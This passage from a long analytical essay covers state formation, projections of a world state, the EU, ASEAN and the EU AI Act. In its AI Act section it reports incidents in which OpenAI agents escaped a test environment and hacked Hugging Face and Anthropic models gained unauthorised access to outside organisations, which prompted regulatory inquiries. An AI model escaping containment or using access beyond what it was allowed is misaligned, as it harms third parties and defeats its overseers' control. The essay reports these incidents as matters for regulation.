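Henri Claessen and Renée Hagesteijn raised a more general objection in *On State Formation and Territorial Expansion* (2012). They asked whether expansion had produced the state or the state had produced expansion, noting that several Greek city-states had formed without expanding, while the Huron and the Iroquois had expanded without forming states. Spencer replied that each promotes the other, because conquered land supports more officials, who make it possible to hold more land. Rulers in ancient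 Angkor, who lacked secure legitimacy and had to cross difficult forest, conquered their neighbours but soon lost them. That case fits Spencer's view that conquest without administration does not last, but it also suggests that subjects have to accept a ruler's right to govern them.

### Shared need

In *Nonzero*, Wright treated mutual gain as central to history. The title refers to game theory's non-zero-sum games, in which all players can win or all can lose, rather than one gaining at another's expense. Wright argued that better communication, travel and trade kept creating opportunities for people to benefit one another, and that societies grew larger and more complex as people took them. War also fits this account, because it gives people on the same side a strong common interest. The argument is hard to test as a whole, since almost any lasting institution benefits somebody.

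Some cases support it. Claessen and Hagesteijn describe the Betsileo of Madagascar, rice farmers who built hilltop forts in the early seventeenth century for protection from slave hunters. So many people took refuge there that keeping order required stronger leaders, and clan heads who already had some sacred standing took on the task. A state grew out of these arrangements without anyone having planned it. In West Africa, by their account, the kingdom of Ghana developed from the need to protect caravans, markets and gold mines. Neither people had to be conquered, contrary to Carneiro's rule that no community gives up its independence willingly. But the Betsileo still united under threat, because they needed to defend themselves against outsiders.

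Ancient Iraq provides a better test of shared need without an enemy. *The Economic Origins of Government* (2023), by the economists Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring, uses shifts in the course of the region's rivers. Farming households could water their fields on their own as long as a river ran past them. When the river moved away, they needed a canal that no household could dig alone. The land also became less valuable to anyone who wanted to live off the farmers' harvests. Governments should therefore have been more likely to appear where a river had moved away if they began as a way to cooperate, and less likely if they began as a way to extract wealth.

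The economists divided southern Iraq into small squares and used archaeological surveys to follow each one over time. They compared squares that lost their river with squares that did not, before and after the shift. Where the river had moved away, states became more likely to form, people built more canals, and communities began to pay tribute. Because farmers did not cause the rivers to move, this comparison is stronger evidence about causes than an association between canals and states. The tribute leaves some doubt about whether these governments stayed cooperative. Whoever controls a canal can cut off the water, so a government that began as a joint project could soon have used that power to extract payments from farmers.

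This result need not contradict the 2022 test, in which irrigation and public works had no reliable effect. Allen and his co-authors explain how governments first arose among neighbouring households in one region, while Turchin and colleagues predict century by century how large and complex societies became across the world. Shared need may well have started some governments that war later enlarged.

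### The same causes at world scale

Carneiro's reasoning implies that the whole earth should be an ideal setting for conquest, because states have claimed nearly all the habitable land and the defeated cannot leave the planet. But his mechanism also requires the victor to gain more than it loses. In the Peruvian valleys, the winner gained fields and tribute. A state that attacks a nuclear power can lose its own cities even if its army wins, and no tribute would make up for that. According to a Spanish chronicler whom Carneiro quotes, the Incas tried persuasion before force, and small neighbours usually gave in because the army stood ready. Such persuasion would not work on a nuclear power, because carrying out the threat would expose the attacker to the same losses.

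Conquerors could still absorb states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, but this would reduce the number of polities without uniting the great powers. Conquest could unite those only if a new technology let one side disarm the others. Bostrom lists such a decisive lead among the routes to a singleton. If Carneiro were right that no polity ever gives up its sovereignty unless forced, the rest of the world would have no peaceful route to union either. But the members of the European Union have given up some of their sovereignty without being conquered, so his rule is at least too strong for partial unions.

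Distance is no longer much of an obstacle to a world administration, since an order can reach the other side of the world in less than a second, and states already know how to divide authority into narrow offices. Better communications make such an administration feasible, but they don't give anyone a reason to set it up. The early states Spencer describes paid their officials with resources from the neighbours they annexed. A world administration would have no neighbours to annex, so its own members would have to agree to pay for it.

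Shared need can give people a reason to cooperate even without an outside enemy. Farmers may all need a canal, and states have a common interest in stopping a disease that crosses borders. But when everyone benefits, each state is tempted to leave the work to others. States are also harder to monitor, since governments can hide a laboratory, whereas households along an abandoned riverbed could see who came to dig. Shared need is the strongest candidate for a cause that works worldwide, but it also has the least encouraging historical record. The 2022 test found no sign that it had made polities large.

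Competition between polities favours well-organised ones because less organised ones lose to them or copy them, so it works only where there is more than one polity. It could in principle reduce today's states to a few large blocs, but a polity that included everyone would have no outside rival to keep it together. On Turchin and Gavrilets's theory, the burden of supporting its top layer would then give its members a reason to leave.

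In *Characteristic Processes of Human Evolution Caused the Anthropocene and May Obstruct Its Global Solutions* (2023), Timothy Waring, Zachary Wood and Eörs Szathmáry argue that human evolution has long favoured larger groups that exploited their surroundings more intensively. The Anthropocene is a name for the present age, in which human activity dominates the natural environment. These groups succeeded because of shared cultural traits, such as technical and legal systems. Protecting the planet would probably require similar traits at the global level, but there is only one global society, so selection among societies cannot produce them. Competition among existing groups also works against joint restraint, because a country that uses less of a resource may leave more for its rivals.

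The argument is about the environment, but it also applies to dangerous technologies. A state that forgoes a powerful weapon, or slows its research to make it safer, may fall behind one that does neither. If so, the process that built large polities pushes the largest of them apart, which is worse for global coordination than if the process were absent.

This is a good argument against expecting global institutions to emerge on their own, as the extrapolation from bands to nation states to a singleton suggests, but it is less persuasive as an argument that people cannot build them. Governments also design institutions, bargain over them and borrow ideas from smaller bodies, none of which requires competition with another global society. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry themselves propose research and policies meant to change the pattern.

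Another reply is that a shared danger can lead states to unite, as a rival can. Wright's example of a purely non-zero-sum game is the Apollo 13 mission of 1970, whose three astronauts would either all get home in their damaged spacecraft or all die. A danger to everyone could give states a similar common interest, as slave hunters did for the Betsileo, and governments have formed unions under threat before. But unlike the astronauts, states facing a dangerous technology may also hope to profit from it, and they may disagree about whether the danger is real.

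The powers of Carneiro's war leaders lapsed after each war and became permanent only where fighting kept recurring. One frightening accident might likewise persuade states to accept strict controls for a few years, but the world cannot count on repeated catastrophes to keep those controls in place. Rival armies also destroyed badly organised polities and left better ones for others to imitate. An engineered pandemic would not reliably spare the countries that had taken precautions, so states would have to agree on safeguards before they knew from experience which ones work.

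## Whether the growth is heading for a world state

If polities keep getting larger and fewer, eventually only one will be left. Several scholars have tried to calculate when, and their dates range from about 2200 to 5000.

### The projected dates

The anthropologist Raoul Naroll studied past empires and in 1967 gave even odds of a world state by 2200. In 1973 Louis Marano projected the growth of the largest empire to the point where it would cover all the world's land. In 1978 Carneiro projected the decline in the number of political units, and in 1997 Taagepera did the same for the effective number of polities, which gives larger polities more weight. Taagepera and Nemčok revised those estimates in 2024.

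| Projection | What it extends | Date of a single polity |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll | the record of past empires | even odds by 2200 |
| Carneiro | number of political units | about 2300 |
| Marano | area of the largest empire | about 3500 |
| Taagepera | effective number by area | about 3800 |
| Taagepera | effective number by population | about 4300 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | effective number by area | about 3700 |
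| Taagepera and Nemčok | effective number by population | about 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | both, combined with the size of the top state | about 4600 |

The two earliest dates depend on strong assumptions. Naroll assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, and he saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union itself to shrink, but it broke up 24 years later. Taagepera remarked that someone could have said the same of the British Empire seventy years before Naroll.

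Carneiro's date of 2300 requires the number of polities to fall much faster than it has in the past. By his figures, it fell from 600,000 around 1000 BC to 193 in 2005, an average decline of about 0.27 per cent a year. At that rate, it would reach one around the year 4000, close to Taagepera's dates. To reach one by 2300, the decline since 2005 would have to average about 1.8 per cent a year.

Taagepera assumed a constant rate because he had no theoretical reason to expect it to speed up or slow down. Small changes in that rate matter over such a long period. His curve by area falls by 0.19 per cent a year, and at 0.18 per cent it would reach one about two centuries later. The observed values also differ from the curve by up to a factor of ten in either direction. The lower edge of that band reaches one around 2600, so he thought even a brief world state highly unlikely before then. The upper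 edge does not reach one until nearly 5000.

A single world polity would hold all the land and all the people, so the curves by area and by population should reach one polity at the same time. Taagepera's best fits reached it five centuries apart, though he showed that slightly different curves could meet there in 3982. The gap grew to thirteen centuries in the 2024 revision, which suggests that at least one of the trends cannot continue unchanged until only one polity remains.

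Taagepera and Nemčok themselves warn that "projections are not predictions" and call the immediate future wide open. In 1997 Taagepera said that such extrapolations remain highly speculative until someone can explain quantitatively what produces the trend. He also gave a reason to doubt that it will continue. Record-breaking empires often grew by claiming nearly empty land, and states have now divided up almost all of it outside Antarctica. To set a new record, a state would have to conquer or merge with others.

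Mergers would have to be enormous to bring the world close to a single state. Even if Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia became one country, the effective number of polities by area would still be about 4.5.

### A century of shrinking states

Since the late nineteenth century, states have on average become smaller. The political scientists David Lake and Angela O'Mahony found in 2004 that the average territory of independent states, excluding colonies, doubled in the nineteenth century and then declined. Cederman, Girardin and Müller-Crepon tried to explain this reversal in *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size* (2023), later revised as a chapter of Cederman, Girardin and colleagues' *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State* (2025). They report that average state size halved over the twentieth century, returning to its early nineteenth-century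 level.

They attribute the change mainly to ethnic nationalism, which they define as the doctrine that the borders of states and nations should coincide. Nationalism makes the average state smaller when it encourages ethnic groups to secede from a shared state, and larger when it encourages states that divide one group to unify. A state may also take a neighbour's province because its own ethnic group lives there, but this leaves the average size unchanged.

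To test the explanation, Cederman and colleagues combined digital maps of state borders, covering Europe from 1816 and the world from 1886, with historical maps of where ethnic groups lived. For each state, they calculated the chance that two randomly chosen inhabitants belonged to different groups and the extent to which borders divided the state's dominant group. They then compared how long states went before gaining or losing territory.

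In Europe, ethnically mixed states lost territory sooner, and states whose dominant group also lived across the border gained territory sooner. The result for losses also held worldwide, but the result for gains was less clear. Neither condition had an effect in Europe between 1490 and 1790, which suggests that nationalism made ethnic diversity a threat to borders after the French Revolution.

The researchers counted 136 secessions worldwide from 1886 to 2017, and only 21 cases in which one state absorbed another. They classified 133 of the secessions as ethnic. Just three of the absorptions joined states with the same dominant group: Vietnam in 1975, and Germany and Yemen in 1990.

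Cederman and colleagues also recalculated the average size of states with only the ethnic border changes, and then with only the others. The ethnic changes alone produced a decline close to the real one. With only the other changes, average size rose until the Second World War and then fell gently. They caution that these are not full alternative histories, since removing one kind of border change might also have altered the other.

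The figure of 133 out of 136 is weaker evidence for nationalism than it looks. A secession counts as ethnic if the old and new states have different dominant groups, and most colonies that left a European empire would meet this test whatever their reasons for leaving. Many then kept their colonial borders and remained ethnically mixed, which a movement to match states to nations would not produce. The political scientist Ryan Griffiths puts more weight on international norms after 1945, which favoured self-determination over conquest. The evidence for nationalism is stronger in Europe, where it first united Germany and Italy and later helped break up the Habsburg and Ottoman empires.

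### Why small states can prosper

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explain the size of states as a trade-off. A large state spreads the cost of government over more taxpayers, but its citizens want more varied things, so more of them live under policies they dislike.

A simple version of the model shows how this works. Imagine people spread evenly along a line of length 1, where each person's position represents the policy they want. The line is divided into N equal states, and each government chooses the policy in the middle of its stretch. People are then, on average, 1/(4N) away from their government's policy. If each government costs k, shared across the whole population, and each unit of distance costs a person c, the average cost per person is:

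kN + c/(4N)

The first term rises with the number of states and the second falls. The total is lowest when N = ½√(c/k). With k = 1 and c = 64, four states are best, at a cost of 8 per person. Eight states would cost 10 and a single world state 17. One state is better than two only when k is greater than c/8, that is, when the saving from running one fewer government outweighs the extra disagreement.

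Alesina and Spolaore argue that globalisation and democracy lead to smaller and more numerous states. One advantage of a large state is that it gives its firms a large home market. When borders are open, firms in a small state can sell to the whole world, so the state no longer needs to be big to be rich. Democracy also favours smaller states because it gives people with unusual preferences more say over who governs them.

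Economic integration may not end in a world state. Open trade increases the ties between polities, but it also makes it easier for them to stay politically independent. These ties can grow because they do not require states to merge.

The evidence for the model is mixed. *Accounting for the Size of Nations*, a study of the Soviet breakup, used protests in 184 provinces to estimate the demand for secession and found strong evidence of a trade-off between size and diversity. But Lake and O'Mahony found little support for economies of scale, open trade or diversity as explanations of the worldwide decline in the size of states, partly because they lacked data on how ethnic composition had changed. Open trade also poorly explains the breakup of the Habsburg and Ottoman empires, which collapsed around the end of the First World War, after the war had badly disrupted world trade.

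In the same model, an expensive task that everyone wants done in much the same way could make larger states attractive again, because it raises k without raising c. Protection against a worldwide danger might be such a task. But states could also pay for that one task together and stay separate in everything else.

### Whether the reversal breaks the trend

Measured by area, the breakup of empires brought the world back towards its long-run trend. Taagepera's curve gives an effective number of about 33.5 for 1925, when the British Empire was at its peak, but the observed number was 9. The curve does not fall to 9 until around 2600, so the world of 1925 was nearly seven centuries ahead of it. For 1995 the curve gives 29 and the observed number was 24, which put the world only about a century ahead.

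The number by population gives the opposite result. The fitted curve gives about 6 for 1995, but the observed number was 15. The curve passed that level around AD 900, so the world was about eleven centuries behind the trend. Part of the gap reflects China's falling share of humanity, but the lag still matters because a world state would have to govern people as well as land.

Average state size exaggerates the loss of concentration when many small states appear. It equals the total area divided by the number of states, so the independence of a tiny island lowers it as much as the independence of Canada. But Taagepera's measure by area gives small states very little weight, and its rise between 1925 and 1995 also indicates a loss of concentration, so the reversal is real.

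Political fragmentation may not go much further, at least by area. Taagepera estimated that the effective number of states would stay below 30 even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India. The world would become as fragmented as it was in 1500 only if several large countries with fairly uniform languages broke up, which he thought unlikely.

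The reversal therefore does not refute the five-thousand-year trend measured by area, because a century is a short time in such a series and the observed values have often been much further from the curve. But since the trend is consistent with a century of movement in the opposite direction, it is also of very little use for predicting the next century.

### Wendt's road to a world state

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt based his argument on the desire of people and groups to be recognised as equals with rights and identities of their own, rather than on a fitted curve. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, summarise his view that unequal recognition could not last because those denied equality will fight for it, and suppressing them takes a lot of resources. In this view, the dominant side is also dissatisfied, because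 respect from people it considers inferior means little to it.

Wendt described five stages:

1. **A system of states.** States do not accept each other's right to exist, and any of them may be conquered. The insecurity gives them a reason to recognise each other as sovereign.
2. **A society of states.** States now accept each other's sovereignty, so they fight for more limited aims. But they still use war to settle disputes, and their citizens still die in it.
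3. **A world society.** States settle disputes peacefully and extend recognition to each other's citizens. They have no joint defence against a rogue state that breaks the peace.
4. **Collective security.** States defend each other against any aggressor. Each can still withdraw, so nobody's recognition is guaranteed.
5. **A world state.** States give up the right to withdraw, and a common authority with a monopoly on legitimate organised violence enforces everyone's recognition.

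He guessed that the process would take about 200 years, but his argument does not depend on the timing and allows for setbacks. If states can fall back from every stage except the last, and always have at least some minimum chance of moving forward, they will eventually reach the last stage and stay there.

This reasoning holds only if a world state would be permanent, even though it would have no outside rival to help hold it together. It also fails if something else, such as human extinction, ends the process first, or if the chance of further progress falls towards zero. A few nuclear-armed blocs that leave each other alone might be imperfect by Wendt's standards and still last for a very long time.

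The political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that calling a world state inevitable leaves too little room for human choice. Wendt was best known for arguing that "anarchy is what states make of it", meaning that the ideas states share determine how they behave without a common government. If so, states could also choose to keep the present order or make it worse. Wendt replied that people can choose freely even if the outcome is fixed, because they can affect how and when a world state forms while the struggle for recognition continues to undermine any arrangement short of one.

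The reply shows that choice and inevitability can coexist, but not that a world state is inevitable. People might be content with recognition from their own state and a few neighbours. In the past century and a half, groups seeking recognition have founded their own states far more often than they have merged with others. A defender of Wendt could say that groups must become equals before they can unite as equals. But then both secession and unification would count as progress towards a world state, and it is hard to say what evidence could count against the theory.

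### A forecast of one or two centuries

Jebari and Adler expect a "world system of governance", which need not be a world state. They mean global institutions that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A close union of sovereign states could qualify, so their forecast is easier to fulfil than the projections of a single polity.

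They expect such a system to emerge within one or two centuries, though later in the paper they say a few centuries. They argue that three rival schools of international relations all contain reasons to expect it. Some realists, who emphasise power and survival, think nuclear weapons make independent states too insecure to last in their present form. Constructivists, who emphasise shared ideas, can point to the struggle for recognition that Wendt describes. Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to reinforce each other until war becomes almost impossible.

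The schools agree less than they seem to, because they are internally divided and the writers who expect a world system have different ones in mind. The realist Daniel Deudney wants several authorities to share control over weapons of mass destruction so that none can use them alone, whereas Wendt expects a single monopoly on legitimate violence. Another realist, John Mearsheimer, thinks institutions mostly serve the interests of powerful states, so states that want to keep their sovereignty will not peacefully submit to them. He also argues that the oceans prevent any state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler reply that modern technology has made oceans less of an obstacle, but they leave the objection about institutions largely unanswered.

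Earlier forecasts based on nuclear weapons have not been accurate. James Burnham argued in 1947 that these weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with sole control of them. Nearly eighty years later, neither has happened.

Jebari and Adler base their timing on about fifty years of growth in institutions and trade. They cite the law of the sea, the International Criminal Court, and a rise in world trade from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. Over much the same period, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. More trade is evidence of stronger ties, but if Alesina and Spolaore are right, it can also help small states stay independent.

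The liberal part of the forecast also assumes that democracy will keep spreading. Cederman and colleagues argue that liberal analysts were slow to notice a shift from globalisation to nationalist geopolitics, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's wish to incorporate Taiwan. A retreat from cooperation may not last for centuries, but a forecast based on only fifty years should allow for it.

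### The opposite extrapolation

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers historical evidence for and against an eventual world government. Like Bostrom, he describes a trend towards higher levels of organisation, which he traces back to the evolution of single cells into complex organisms and social groups. Extending this trend suggests that a world government will form. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and the simplest extrapolation is that none ever will.

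Estimates of the chance of a world state depend heavily on which years count as evidence. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of something that has never happened from the number of times it could have happened but did not. If every year since the first states, about 5,000, counts as an opportunity for a world state, the chance of one appearing in the next century is about 2 per cent. If only the last 150 years count, on the grounds that nobody could send messages around the world quickly enough before the telegraph, the chance is about 40 per cent.

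Neither figure is a serious forecast, because the rule ignores everything known about present-day states. The comparison shows that the absence of past world states is strong evidence only if people could have created one. Assadi himself notes that the technology for a world government capable of solving global coordination problems did not exist for most of history. Lack of precedent also did not stop earlier empires from growing larger than any before them.

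Existing states may also be a poor guide to who would create a world government. Assadi imagines someone in AD 600 asking whether one state would rule the whole Middle East and North Africa. That person would probably have looked at the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. A new ideology could upset today's forecasts in the same way, and it could lead to further division as easily as to unity.

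### Whether unification could come in time

Taagepera's fitted curve by area falls by about 17 per cent a century. If the effective number fell at that rate from its 1995 value of 24, it would still be about 20 in 2095 and 16 in 2195. The curve by population falls by only about 8 per cent a century. Neither rate would bring the world close to a single polity within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

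Political change can also happen in jumps, as it did between 650 and 500 BC. Another such jump could unite the world much sooner than the average rate suggests. But Taagepera found only two clear jumps and a doubtful third in five thousand years, so nobody can count on another happening when it is needed.

How long the world can wait depends on how great the danger is. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate Jebari and Adler cite, puts the chance of human extinction or irreversible social collapse this century at about one in six. This is a personal judgement and may be far off. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have about a 69 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster for two more centuries, but only about a 4 per cent chance of avoiding one until the year 3800.

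## Supranational unions and what states hand over to them

The European Union is the strongest case of states giving up part of their sovereignty without being conquered. Its 27 members let it make laws that override their own in trade, competition and many other fields, but they have kept control of their armies and nearly all of their taxes. Whether such a union could ever include the whole world depends on why its members gave up some powers and kept others.

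### How Union law binds a government

The Union's powers come from treaties that every member has ratified, and it may act only where those treaties allow. The European Commission, its executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national ministers sit, must then agree on a text. For most laws the Council needs only a qualified majority of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. A government may therefore have to apply a law it voted against.

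Under most treaties, only governments can complain when another government breaks the rules. But in 1963 the Union's Court of Justice held that a Dutch transport firm, Van Gend en Loos, could rely on the founding treaty before a Dutch court to challenge a customs duty on a chemical from West Germany. Lawyers call this direct effect. A year later, the Court held that law made under the treaties takes precedence over national law, even over an act that a parliament passes later. That case involved Flaminio Costa, an Italian who had refused to pay his electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation of the power companies.

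A government that breaks Union law can therefore lose a case to its own citizens in its own courts, and defying those courts usually does it more harm at home than defying a foreign tribunal. For example, a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect across the Union on 2 December 2026. People can enforce it directly in court as well as complain to the authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

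Several national constitutional courts accept the precedence of EU law only as far as their own constitutions permit. In 2020, Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

The Commission can also sue a member state, and the Court can fine a state that ignores a judgment. In 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million for disregarding a ruling on asylum, plus €1 million for each further day it failed to comply. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission began deducting the money from funds owed to the country. Such deductions work well against a country that receives more from the Union than it contributes, but less well against a rich one.

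Enforcement can also come too late. In 2015 the Council decided to spread 120,000 asylum seekers across the Union, although the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against it. Hungary challenged the decision and lost, but still took nobody in. The Court found Hungary in breach in 2020, more than two years after the scheme expired.

### What the members kept

The European Union has no army, and its police agency, Europol, cannot arrest anyone. Its regular budget is about 1 per cent of its members' combined national income, while their own governments spend close to half of that income. The Union cannot levy an income tax, and every member must approve any change in how it raises money.

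Each EU member can veto most foreign policy decisions, including sanctions. In 2022 Hungary held up a ban on Russian oil until the others exempted oil delivered by pipeline.

Members can also leave. The United Kingdom voted to do so in June 2016 and left in January 2020, after long negotiations but without threat of force. Wendt's world state would begin only when its members gave up this right. The right to leave means that a government could escape a safety rule on a dangerous technology by withdrawing, if it was willing to lose the other benefits of membership.

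### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, became a major issue after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Parliament wanted binding duties for their developers, but France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct. The negotiators' compromise included binding duties, and all 27 governments endorsed it in February 2024. The Act is a regulation, a type of Union law that takes effect in every member state without a national law.

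Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, have extra duties. A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The Commission can also designate other models. *Article 55* of the Act requires the developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies outside the Union have the same duties if they offer their models there.

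These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

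It sent its first formal questions in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about twenty on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms.

Two incidents had made the questions urgent. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but its AI Office considered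 them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the Union had been affected, and what they had changed since (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. In September he had said that "the AI Act is fully enforced", as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. This was an overstatement, since four months after gaining its powers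 the Commission had announced no restriction or fine against either company.

The Act may not even cover these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research before they go on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts tests beyond the Commission's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the Union's market. If the risk is catastrophic, applying the rules only at that point could be too late. The Commission may have a better argument in Article 55, which also covers risks that stem from a model's development.

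The Union is also short of staff. In July the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the Union has too little capacity to check (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission is building secure test environments to examine models itself (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*), which would meet part of this complaint.

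Even with enough staff, the Commission could take a model off the European market but could not stop an American company from training it or using it elsewhere. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because member states kept control of those areas. Still, the Union has made some of the world's most powerful AI companies answer detailed questions about their failures. Malta or Estonia could hardly have done that alone. The companies reply in large part because the Union controls access to a market of 450 million people.

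### ASEAN as a forum

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven members and a population of nearly 700 million, far larger than the European Union's. Its members decide by consensus, so they cannot outvote an unwilling government. ASEAN has no court whose rulings override national law. If a member seriously breaks the ASEAN charter, the matter goes to the national leaders, who also decide by consensus.

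ASEAN's members can do little when one of them breaks an agreement. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, its commander met ASEAN's leaders and agreed to a plan that called for an immediate end to the violence, but the army kept fighting. The other members stopped inviting its generals to their summits, but they could not fine Myanmar and had no large common budget from which to withhold money.

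ASEAN's approach to AI is similar. In 2024 it published a guide to AI governance and ethics, which companies and governments don't have to follow.

ASEAN's members can make binding treaties with one another, and in 1995 they signed one to keep nuclear weapons out of Southeast Asia. But each new obligation binds only the states that consent to it. A state that joins the European Union consents once to a way of making laws and may later have to obey laws it opposed. This is the main difference between a union and a forum such as ASEAN, and it matters for a fast-moving technology because nobody can write all the necessary rules in advance.

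### Whether a union needs an enemy

The American political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that federations begin as a bargain among political leaders with military aims (described in Volden 2004, *Origin, Operation, and Significance*). In his account, some leaders give up independence because a larger government can protect them or help them expand. Riker later wrote that every successful federation must have involved "a significant external or internal threat or a significant opportunity for aggression" (quoted in *Riker Federalism in Handbook of Political Science*, adambrown.info).

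A union of the whole world would have no outside enemy and nobody left to conquer. Riker's theory could still apply because it includes "internal" threats, and states might unite out of fear of each other or of a common danger. But including internal threats also makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any group of states faces some significant threat. A second objection in the notes on adambrown.info is that Riker's test starts from federations that succeeded. Threatened states often choose an alliance instead, so a threat may be necessary for a federation but not sufficient.

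McNamara and Kelemen (2021), in *State-building and the European Union*, argue that power has historically become most centralised where leaders faced both market and security pressures. The Union grew out of market pressures without comparable military pressure, so it acquired strong legal authority but little fiscal, administrative or coercive capacity. Its enforcement of the AI Act fits this description. The Commission can order a recall across 27 countries, but had only 36 people to evaluate the models.

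But Western Europe did face a military threat when the Union's predecessors began, because the Soviet army stood in the middle of Germany. In 1952 the six founding members signed a treaty to create a common European army, but the French parliament blocked it in 1954. NATO and American troops provided the defence instead. McNamara and Kelemen can reply that the Union itself never had to meet the threat. But then it matters whether threatened states have an alliance to turn to, as well as how dangerous their enemy is.

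Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2022) faults the two for neglecting the period in which the Union arose. The objection is important because the founding members already had armies, tax offices and welfare systems, unlike many of the territories that early kings brought together. If established states are the obstacle, a new threat may not turn the Union into a state. A world union would have the same difficulty, since all its members would already be states.

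### Growth by consent and the response to Russia

The Union grew from six founding members in the 1950s to 28 in 2013, before the British left. Every state joined by consent, which shows a union can expand a long way without conquest. This growth does not refute Riker, whose claim concerned federations, because the Union lacks a federation's army and taxes.

The European Union's growth would be hard to repeat worldwide. Only European states may join, and the Union turned Morocco down in 1987 for that reason. Applicants must be democracies with market economies, and every existing member has to approve them. Many applicants were small or poor countries with much to gain from entering the large, rich market next to them. The United States, China and India have no such neighbour. After about seventy years, the Union contains 5 to 6 per cent of the world's population.

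Majority voting would be even harder for the great powers to accept. Germany has almost a fifth of the Union's population, which gives it considerable weight in the Council. The United States would have about 4 per cent of a world union's population, so under the same rule the other members could easily outvote it. A veto for each great power would make joining more attractive, but the union would then work more like a forum for the states whose weapons and laboratories matter most.

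Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested McNamara and Kelemen's argument by putting the Union under serious security pressure. Ukraine applied for membership within days and began accession talks in 2024. The Union helped pay for weapons for Ukraine through a fund outside its regular budget, and in 2025 it agreed to borrow up to €150 billion to lend to members for defence purchases. Late that year its members also voted by majority to keep Russia's central-bank assets frozen indefinitely, so a single government could no longer end the freeze by refusing to renew it.

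These steps gave the Union more financial power but no troops. Member states use the loans to buy equipment for their national armies, on which they spent about €343 billion in 2024. Finland and Sweden, which had belonged to the Union since 1995, responded to the invasion by joining NATO. So far the threat has mostly strengthened national armies and NATO. Centralisation can take decades, so a few years of war are not enough to show whether the threat will lead to it.

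The Union took its largest step towards common finances in response to the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020 its members agreed to borrow €750 billion together for the recovery, five times the later sum for defence loans. States can therefore pool a great deal of money against a non-military danger. But they did so after the pandemic had struck, as a temporary measure, and mainly to repair their economies rather than to prevent the next outbreak.

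## Trade law and why states obey it

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, including the United States, China and India. Like ASEAN, it cannot override national law or withhold common funds from a government that disobeys. Even so, governments that lost a WTO case usually changed the policy in question, at least until recently. Trade law can therefore help explain how great powers keep common rules with no authority above them. The period since 2019 also shows what happens when the most powerful member stops supporting those rules.

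### Ceilings, equal treatment and exceptions

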